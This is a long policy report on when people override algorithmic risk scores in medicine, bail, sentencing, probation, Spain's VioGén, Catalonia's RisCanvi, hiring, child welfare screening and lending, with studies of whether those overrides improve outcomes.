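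In existing policy attached to its *Minimum Payer Communication Quality Standards* (2025), the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, opposes any requirement to use AI as a condition of payment. It also holds that if a mandate to use AI prevents someone from reducing a risk, whoever issued the mandate should bear all the liability. That would help a clinician who is forbidden to depart from the software. It would help much less under a rule like the imaging programme's, because a doctor who may ignore the advice can still prevent the harm.

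A clinician who is safe from lawsuits may still fear a penalty from their employer. The AMA holds that doctors should face no penalty for declining to use AI while standards of care are still changing, but an employee cannot enforce a professional body's position as law. The position also concerns declining to use a system, which is different from consulting one and then rejecting its answer.

The AMA's policy offers nurses less because it generally calls for a "qualified human" to be able to override a model, but defines that human as a licensed physician. Nurses also receive faulty alerts. One alert in the study of malfunctions prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if depression appears anywhere on the patient's list of past and present problems, whatever the reason for admission. A nurse who has just spoken to the patient may have good grounds to dismiss the alert, but to do so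 without worrying about their job, they would need protection from the hospital as well as from lawsuits.

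## How free are judges and officers to depart from a risk score?

US judges can usually depart from a risk score, although some must give a reason. Probation officers can often replace a tool's risk level with their own, and when they do, they nearly always raise it. In Spain, police who assess women reporting abuse may raise the level a computer assigns, but the current protocol has no rule that lets them lower it.

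### From a score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime before trial, while a sentencing tool estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Many tools add up points for facts such as earlier convictions. The one Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 counted 0–5 points as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*.

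A court system needs a decision table to turn a score into a recommendation. The table matches scores with outcomes such as release, supervision or detention. Suppose 15 of every 100 people with a moderate score miss a court date. One county may release them all and send reminders, while another requires bail. The two counties can agree on the prediction and still disagree about how many people to jail to prevent one missed hearing. Statisticians can check the figure of 15 against court records, but choosing between the tables is a policy decision.

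In 2011, Kentucky's legislature made release without a money payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. Only people with 13 points or fewer therefore got a favourable recommendation. If the legislature had drawn the line at 5, everyone with 6 to 13 points would have lost the recommendation, though their predicted risk would have been the same.

New Jersey's table also factors in the charge, so Hassan Travis got a recommendation against release despite his low scores. A judge who released him would have been rejecting the state's policy on robbery charges, not its prediction about him.

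### A score that may count but not decide

The leading US case on sentencing scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates three kinds of risk from 1 to 10. All three of his scores were high. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

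Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process because he couldn't check their accuracy, they described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and they took his gender into account. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the formula secret. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers fed into the tool and dispute the result with other evidence, that a judge who also weighs other factors can still tailor the sentence to the defendant, and that including gender makes the predictions more accurate.

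But the court also restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

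- the formula is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The restrictions are hard to apply. The court lets judges use a low score to divert someone from prison but forbids them to use a score to decide whether someone goes there, and for a borderline defendant these are the same decision. Similarly, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison, regardless of the instructions.

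Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. This distinction works when the judge would pass the same sentence without the score, but if the score changes the sentence, the judge has relied on it at least in part.

A more basic objection is that a judge can't sensibly weigh evidence without knowing how good it is. A defence expert testified that the trial court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Supreme Court repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, which she called a mistake. A judge who reads the required warnings learns that a score of 9 may be unreliable, but not whether to treat it as an 8 or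 a 4. A local study of how often people with a 9 reoffend would help, even if the formula stayed secret, but it wouldn't show why the tool had rated a particular person too high.

### How firmly the rules bind judges

*Assessing Risk* reports that US states have made risk tools advisory at sentencing. A state can require the use of a tool without requiring anyone to follow its score. Ohio, for example, has selected a single tool for its courts and probation departments, according to the Ohio Administrative Code's *Ohio Risk Assessment System*. Pretrial release rules sometimes put more pressure on judges to follow the score.

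| State and decision | Status of the score or recommendation | What a judge must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, sentencing | One factor among several | Nothing extra, but other factors must support every sentence |
| Kentucky, bail (2011 law) | Judges must consider the score, and release without payment is the default at low or moderate risk | Give a reason |
| New Jersey, pretrial release | An officer recommends for or against release | Explain in the order any release decision that goes against the recommendation |
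| Illinois, pretrial release | Judges may use a score, but not as the sole basis for denying release | Nothing extra |

Illinois's ban on detaining someone because of a risk score alone leaves judges plenty of room, because a judge who wants to follow a high score can nearly always find a second reason in the charge or the criminal record. New Jersey's Supreme Court set a more specific limit in *Mercedes*. It ruled that a recommendation against release that is based only on the type of charge can't justify detention by itself, except for murder and other crimes that can carry a life sentence.

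Kentucky later stopped requiring a judge's decision in some simple cases. Under an order of the state's Supreme Court, pretrial officers can release many people who face minor charges and have low or moderate scores. A favourable score is nearly binding in those cases, but a person with an unfavourable score simply goes before a judge.

### What Kentucky's judges did with their freedom

Kentucky's 2011 law changed judges' decisions, but much less than its default called for. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

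According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without monetary bail, overruling that default about two thirds of the time.

The 13-point and four-point gains measure different things, because a defendant who pays bail also goes free. Much of the law's early effect was probably to spare a bail payment for people who would have gone free anyway.

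*Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from their pretrial department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. A federal court found the county's bail system unconstitutional, partly because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Wide discretion can therefore create its own legal problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that judges differ widely in how closely they follow such tools, and that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, although the state had meant it as a bail reform.

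Even so, a recommendation can influence judges who are free to ignore it. Kentucky offers an unusual chance to separate its effect from the score's. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) reports that judges there already saw the scores before June 2011. After that, they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants below the cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is probably because a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

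Elections seem to influence judges in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Departing from a recommendation carried more political risk before the vote, although the judges' legal freedom to do so stayed the same.

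US immigration officers lost this kind of cover in 2017, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from its Risk Classification Assessment, the tool that scores people the agency arrests. Officers could still release someone the tool rated low risk, but they had no recommendation to point to if the person then disappeared. If immigration officers respond to blame as Kentucky's judges seem to, the change would have reduced releases even with the same scores and legal powers.

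### Professional override in probation and prisons

When probation or prison staff change the risk level a tool assigns to a person, they call it a "professional override". The level helps determine how closely the agency supervises the person.

Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, explain why an officer might override a tool. An officer might raise the risk level because something the tool doesn't measure may be driving a person's offending, or lower it because a person who scores high is physically incapacitated. At the time of *Loomis*, Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but this figure was not a cap. A strict cap would stop routine overriding, but an officer who had reached it would have to leave any further mistakes uncorrected.

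Agencies limit overrides mainly by restricting the grounds for them and requiring approval. US federal probation officers may override for certain policy reasons, including a sex offence, persistent violence or mental health issues, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten. An officer who raises the risk level of everyone convicted of a sex offence is applying a policy to a category of people, as New Jersey's table does with robbery, and may not be judging each person individually.

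In Oregon, Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 291-078-0020* lets officers move the level of supervision up or down on listed grounds, but they must record a reason. The state doesn't require a supervisor's approval, though counties may. In California, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* does require approval. In what the manual calls an override, officers escalate the decision by emailing a supervisor a justification and a recommended level, and the supervisor enters the change if they approve it.

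Officers can often raise or lower a person's risk level, but they rarely lower it. Orton and colleagues examined the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all overrides among 259,571 people in US federal probation also raised the level, especially for sex offences. Both studies concluded that overrides made the risk levels worse at predicting reoffending.

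Fear of blame may explain this pattern. When an officer lowers someone's level and that person commits a serious crime, the file shows who made the change. When an officer raises a level unnecessarily, the person may have to report more often for years, and nobody can prove that the extra supervision wasn't needed. An agency that wanted more balanced overrides could require approval only for raising a level, or review a sample of cases in which officers raised it.

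A higher level isn't always a burden, however, because it can also give someone access to help. In Canada's federal prisons, a score determines who gets referred to rehabilitation programmes. The Correctional Service of Canada reports that more than half of the women who completed a programme had not initially met the referral criteria and got in through an override. Such a high share of exceptions suggests that the criteria fitted women badly.

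### VioGén and the power to raise a risk level

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, police fill in a form and a system called VioGén assigns a risk level. The level triggers protective measures that the police must carry out. By January 2025, police had completed more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). This interior ministry document contains the protocol for a new version, VioGén-2, which took effect on 30 June 2025.

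The protocol lets officers raise the risk level if signs that the form doesn't cover show that the woman needs more protection. Some of its general passages refer more loosely to officers modifying or disagreeing with the result, but the specific rules for first and later assessments mention only raising the level. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reported that officers could already raise it by hand under the old system.

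A level can still fall when the police fill in a new form. They must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours, at high risk within a week and at medium risk within 30 days. For a woman at low risk, they have 60 days if a court has ordered protective measures and 90 days if it hasn't. Officers can also correct the first form until they send the case file to the court, which they must do within 72 hours.

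There is a good reason to allow overrides only upward, since a woman may be killed if the danger is underestimated. But the required measures take up officers' time, so police who can't lower a level they know is too high may have less time for a woman in greater danger. Under the protocol, officers who lack the staff or equipment for the measures must tell whoever has the power to assign more.

Police rarely used their power to depart from the old VioGén system's scores. They accepted the scores about 95% of the time, officials said in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit by Eticas, gives the same figure. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings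 found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

We can't tell from the 55 deaths how often police should have overridden the system, because if most women receive one of the two lowest levels, even a small risk at those levels will produce many of the deaths. The figures on repeated violence are more useful. About 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. An 8% chance isn't negligible, so an officer who trusted the label would have had too little reason to look further.

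VioGén-2 drops that label, and its lowest level is "low". The protocol acknowledges that some women the old system placed in the bottom category later suffered serious assaults. VioGén-2 does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs don't change as it runs.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that the risk level has far more influence than the protocol states. Officers who see "low risk" first may interpret the woman's story accordingly, and a heavy workload makes it easier to leave the level unchanged. The judge who decides on a restraining order then receives a case that the system has already classified, although the police report also lists each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. Sanz Gallardo expects VioGén-2 to give officers more room for judgment, because it requires a personal safety plan and more information about the woman's circumstances.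 These changes may well improve the assessments, but they don't make it easier for an officer to defend departing from the computer's level.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi when they consider parole, short leave or a transfer to another prison. It estimates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, all prisoners go through a ten-item screening, and staff use a 43-item version for violent offenders and others who need a closer look. Euronews (2024) reported that the tool directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

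About 100 of the 750 staff who use RisCanvi act as validators. They check the algorithm's result against the information their colleagues entered and decide the final risk level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that a low score doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't prevent it. He also said the validators' level matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

Such frequent agreement is a concern because the tool is not very accurate. In a 2014 official report, RisCanvi had rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Both can be true if only about 11 in 100 prisoners reoffend. The tool then flags 8 of those 11, but also 38 of the other 89, so 38 of the 46 prisoners it flags do not reoffend. According to the researcher,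 other well-known tools perform similarly. Catalonia has since changed the cut-offs to reduce false alarms, but a validator who almost always accepts the result will still hold a high rating against many prisoners who would not have reoffended.

Sometimes officers have no current score to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one or had let it expire after six months. Catalonia's government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but the update won't help if staff don't complete assessments on time.

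### How a defendant can challenge a score

The data behind a score are the easiest part to challenge. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could have pointed out any mistakes. Staff may also correct answers. For one tool designed for women, the National Institute of Corrections' *Can we override specific questions or general risk scores in the WRNA?* advises interviewers to change an answer only when the official record contradicts it, not because of their own impressions. This protects a woman from an interviewer's suspicions, but it doesn't help her if the record is wrong.

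A correction helps a defendant more when the defence can see how the score is calculated. With a published points table like Kentucky's, a lawyer who finds a wrongly counted two-point item can show that a score of 14 should be 12, which is low enough for release by default. A lawyer who corrects an answer in COMPAS can't calculate the new score, so someone with access to the software has to run it again. Illinois law requires the court to give the defence the information and scoring system behind any pretrial tool it uses, and lets the defendant challenge the tool's validity. Wisconsin's court did not think due process required access to the formula.

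On appeal, a defendant also has to show that the score affected the decision. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A judge may sincerely believe this and still be mistaken, because people can't easily tell how much a number influenced them. According to AlgorithmWatch, Catalan prisoners would also find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker.

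## How often do people override, and are they right when they do?

Override rates range from under 1% to more than half in the settings researchers have studied. When bail judges, hiring managers and probation officers overrode a model, the results usually got worse. Child welfare screeners and some lenders did better, apparently because they knew things the model didn't. The reliability of these findings depends on how researchers deal with outcomes that nobody can observe.

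### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a pretrial tool assesses 100 defendants and recommends releasing 80 and detaining 20. The judge overrides it 18 times, releasing 10 of the 20 and detaining 8 of the 80. If 3 of the 10 released defendants then miss court, those three overrides turned out badly. But the 8 detained defendants can't miss court, so we can't tell how many of them the judge was right to detain.

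Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the human decision determines whose outcome (the "label") anyone sees. It also arises when a lender or employer rejects an applicant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the problem carries over to models, since a model trained on court records learns only how released defendants behave.

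The problem gets worse when the judge acts on unrecorded information. If a judge releases high-scoring defendants only when a relative promises to drive them to court, their good attendance is weak evidence of how other high scorers would behave. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore such factors. Researchers can avoid assumptions by reporting a range of possible answers, but the range may be too wide to use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by assuming, in effect, that the recorded facts explain whose outcomes are missing.

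Studies of overrides have found several partial solutions.

| Approach | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decision-makers who receive similar cases | Lenient judges reveal how people whom strict judges detain would have behaved | Researchers must extrapolate if no judge releases everyone |
| Randomly choose when the decision-maker sees the model's output | Both groups of cases contain the same mix of people | It gives only a range for how the model would do alone |
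| Randomly choose who may adjust the output | Any difference in results comes from the added discretion | Bad decisions may take longer to show than the study lasts |
| Use an outcome that exists for everyone, such as rearrest among people on probation | No outcomes are missing | The decision may itself change the outcome |
| Study a fault in the model | Researchers know what the score should have been | Even the correct score can be wrong about a person |

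### Most bail judges did worse than the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

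A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests. To avoid mistaking leniency for poor judgment, the researchers asked what would have happened if the tool had released the same number of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They measured the effect of a judge's discretion as

effect = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

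A positive number means the judge did worse than the tool. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskier, but wants to release more people, scores zero.

The tool's misconduct rate is hard to estimate because it depends on defendants whom some judges detained. The researchers estimated it by comparing judges, since defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see misconduct in 14% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 16% if judges released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores. Without the comparison, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

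On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The best judges resembled the weaker ones in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so the researchers think the difference lies in how judges used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the best judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

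These judges generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. An aged care assessor who spends three hours with someone may have far more to add to a score, so the 90% figure may not apply to other professions. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to use them to decide which judges to trust.

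### When the judge did better than the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court commissioner who decided on bail did better than the Public Safety Assessment, the tool New Jersey uses. In a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the tool's assessment in a random half of hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The commissioner's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases where the commissioner had not seen it and in about 25% where the commissioner had. In 70% of the disagreements where the commissioner had seen the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner released the person without it.

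The random split solves part of the selective labels problem. A mistake here means either releasing someone without bail who then offends or misses court, or requiring bail from someone who would have behaved. Let m be the share of all defendants who go free without bail and then misbehave, b the share who must post bail, and r the share who would misbehave if released without bail. Of the people who must post bail, r − m would have misbehaved, so the needless bail decisions are b − (r − m). Adding the bad releases, m, gives

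mistakes = 2m + b − r

Nobody knows r, but it is the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when researchers compare the halves. They need only m and b, which are in the court records.

The commissioner made about as many mistakes with the recommendation as without it. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how many mistakes it would have made. For missed hearings and new violent crimes, they could still conclude that it would have made more mistakes than the commissioner. It tended to require bail from too many people who would have behaved without it.

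This measure weighs a needless bail decision and a bad release equally. An early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful. A county that does might prefer the severe recommendations.

The final results appear in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% without bail when they saw the assessment and 58% when they didn't. But the rate of new criminal activity among all defendants was nearly the same with the assessment (28%) as without it (27%). The researchers' best guess is that the tool barely distinguished risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and that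 bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even a perfect override could seldom have prevented misconduct, though it could still have spared someone a bail payment.

The mid-Atlantic city had tested its tool on local defendants, and the tool predicted misconduct almost as well as much more complex models. That probably explains some of the difference between the two places, because a judge who overrides a tool that predicts poorly is more likely to be right than one who overrides a tool that predicts well.

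### Hiring managers and probation officers

Hiring data, like bail data, are missing some outcomes, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that fill low-skilled service jobs, where half of the workers leave within about three months. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after a firm adopted the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before.

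An exception here means that a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. A manager who fills one job with a yellow applicant while three higher-rated green ones are waiting has made three exceptions, the most possible in that case. On average, the firms made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

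The people hired by managers who made more exceptions weren't more productive, so these managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work. A more serious objection is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had said no would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. But the pattern persisted in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Also, green applicants who were passed over for red ones and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red ones did.

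Police can rearrest people on federal probation at any level of supervision, so researchers can track rearrests for everyone. Cohen and colleagues studied 259,571 people and found that officers overrode the tool's risk level 10.6% of the time, nearly always to raise it. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person who was rearrested within two years had a higher risk level than a person who wasn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Among people whose level officers changed, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56.

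Most of that damage came from overrides under the sex-offence policy, which put 93% of the people affected into the highest level. Their levels then barely predicted who would be rearrested, and accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. When officers overrode for their own reasons, accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes, which would make a correct override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall rearrest rate of people with overrides is 15% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels, but the two rates must match because they cover the same people and the same arrests. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, also by Cohen and colleagues, found that people with overrides were rearrested about as often as others at their original level. The simpler explanation is that the overrides added no information; the other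 is that extra supervision happened to cancel out the extra risk.

The officers' bias towards raising risk levels is only part of the problem. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, which Cohen and colleagues review, most overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy among the people affected still fell.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. When it predicts a high enough risk that the child will end up in care, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

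The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by returning zero where a record existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw on 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen.

Workers investigated only 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, even though leaving one uninvestigated required approval. They investigated 57% of the cases marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. In the cases investigated, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

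The workers gave the tool's scores some weight. After the tool arrived, they investigated more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%.

But the study has limits. Workers showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, so their judgment gave less protection to a family with an inflated middling score. The figures on services cover only investigated families, so they also have the selective labels problem. And the fault was a sudden error in the data, which a person can spot by looking at the family's records. It might be much harder to catch a model that uses the right data but gives too much weight to a factor such as poverty.

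### What lenders add to a credit model

Some suppliers lend to business customers by letting them pay weeks after delivery. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested discretion among 428 such suppliers that all used the same company's credit model. They gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line.

Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better future credit scores. The slider measurably improved credit risk only among private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model presumably knew very little. When suppliers were competing hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales. Those overrides would look bad if judged only by defaults, but the suppliers may have thought the extra sales were worth the risk. The experiment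 was short, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts.

In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans approved by human underwriters. The underwriters did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This seems to contradict the common advice to leave hard cases to humans.

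The two experiments can be reconciled if their cases were hard for different reasons. A car loan can be complicated even when every relevant fact is in the file, and a model can weigh many facts more consistently than a person. A small firm with no public accounts is hard to assess because facts are missing, and a supplier who has dealt with the owner for years can provide some of them. Incentives also matter, because the human underwriters fell further behind at cut-offs where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

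### What recent research changes

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was better.

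That pattern fits the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and people in a laboratory task often have only the information given to the AI. A professional who has met the patient or borrower usually has more to contribute.

Newer research on courts has lowered expectations of both the tools and the judges. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews work from several disciplines and concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. If judges' decisions barely change, a tool can do little good or harm, whatever its quality.

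Recent lending studies are more favourable to people, though only under certain conditions. The presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a lender in Zhejiang, China, that used human decisions until 2020 and let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then returned the decision to loan officers, who receive the AI's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when they used "soft" information that is hard to put into a form, and less when their own interests interfered.

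Instructions may also affect how well people override. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). The hiring and probation studies could only compare overrides that people had chosen to make, but Lu's result suggests that an employer can improve the quality of overrides.

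### Why people leave the power unused

Some professionals almost never override. From 2014, a computer in Poland's labour offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Those it placed in the third profile, for people furthest from work, qualified for very little. Clerks could change the profile, but according to official figures they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Critics blamed clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. The government ended the profiling in 2019.

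Most of the profiles may have been right, but if the computer got just 5% of people wrong, clerks who changed 0.6% of profiles corrected at most one error in eight. The 0.6% figure may understate the clerks' influence, because it leaves out any who steered the interview towards a different profile.

Workload is probably the simplest reason people don't override. Suppose a clerk sees 20 people a day for 20 minutes each, and an override takes another 10 minutes. Overriding a tenth of the profiles would take as long as one appointment every day. If the office counts appointments but not wrong profiles, a careful clerk will look less productive. Targets can discourage overrides more directly. UnitedHealth employees, for example, allegedly had to keep nursing home stays within 1% of a predicted length.

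Extra paperwork also discourages people from overriding, but it doesn't fully explain how often they do. Federal probation officers must get a supervisor's approval for every override and give a detailed justification for any that isn't based on a listed policy, yet they override about one case in ten. Allegheny's screeners also needed approval, and they still declined to investigate a third of the cases marked mandatory. They had made these decisions for years without a score, and the county expected them to keep using their own judgment. Paperwork may deter people more when they already doubt that the decision is theirs.

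Fear of blame also makes agreement the safer choice, as Albright's findings from Kentucky's courts suggest.

Automation bias can stop people from noticing anything to override. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on a machine. Having to answer to others for their decisions reduced this overreliance. The review also describes the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. They have found aversion more often in predictions of what someone will do, where even a good model is frequently wrong. The division is not strict, since doctors dismiss most medication alerts and many pilots don't fully follow collision warnings.

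### Does a right to override excuse a bad model?

The technology policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make flawed tools look safe. An agency can answer any criticism of its model by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and blame that same person when something goes wrong.

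In *Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a score with a secret formula partly because the judge could weigh it against other factors.

Some people do provide real oversight, as Allegheny's screeners did. This is compatible with Green's argument, which does not call for leaving decisions to machines. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can do what the policy asks. Allegheny got its evidence only after it had adopted its algorithm, and only because of a fault that it chose to disclose.

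Removing the override doesn't make an agency more honest about its model. Australia's health department removed the override from aged care assessments but still defended the tool by citing its trials. Testing a tool in advance also can't reveal a fact about one person that the form leaves out.

Green's objection therefore seems right when an agency uses overrides to justify approving a model it could not otherwise justify. The objection is a much weaker reason to deny an override to someone who has met the affected person, because an override may be worth having even if it can't make up for a bad model. A model may also be worth using even if few people override it well.

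### What good overrides have in common

People do best when they add a fact the model didn't have. According to *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussant's presentation, loan officers in the Zhejiang study wrote comments about business prospects, family support, referrals, and the reasons for lawsuits or unusual cash flows. A lawsuit looks bad in a database, but an officer may learn that the borrower is suing a customer who hasn't paid.

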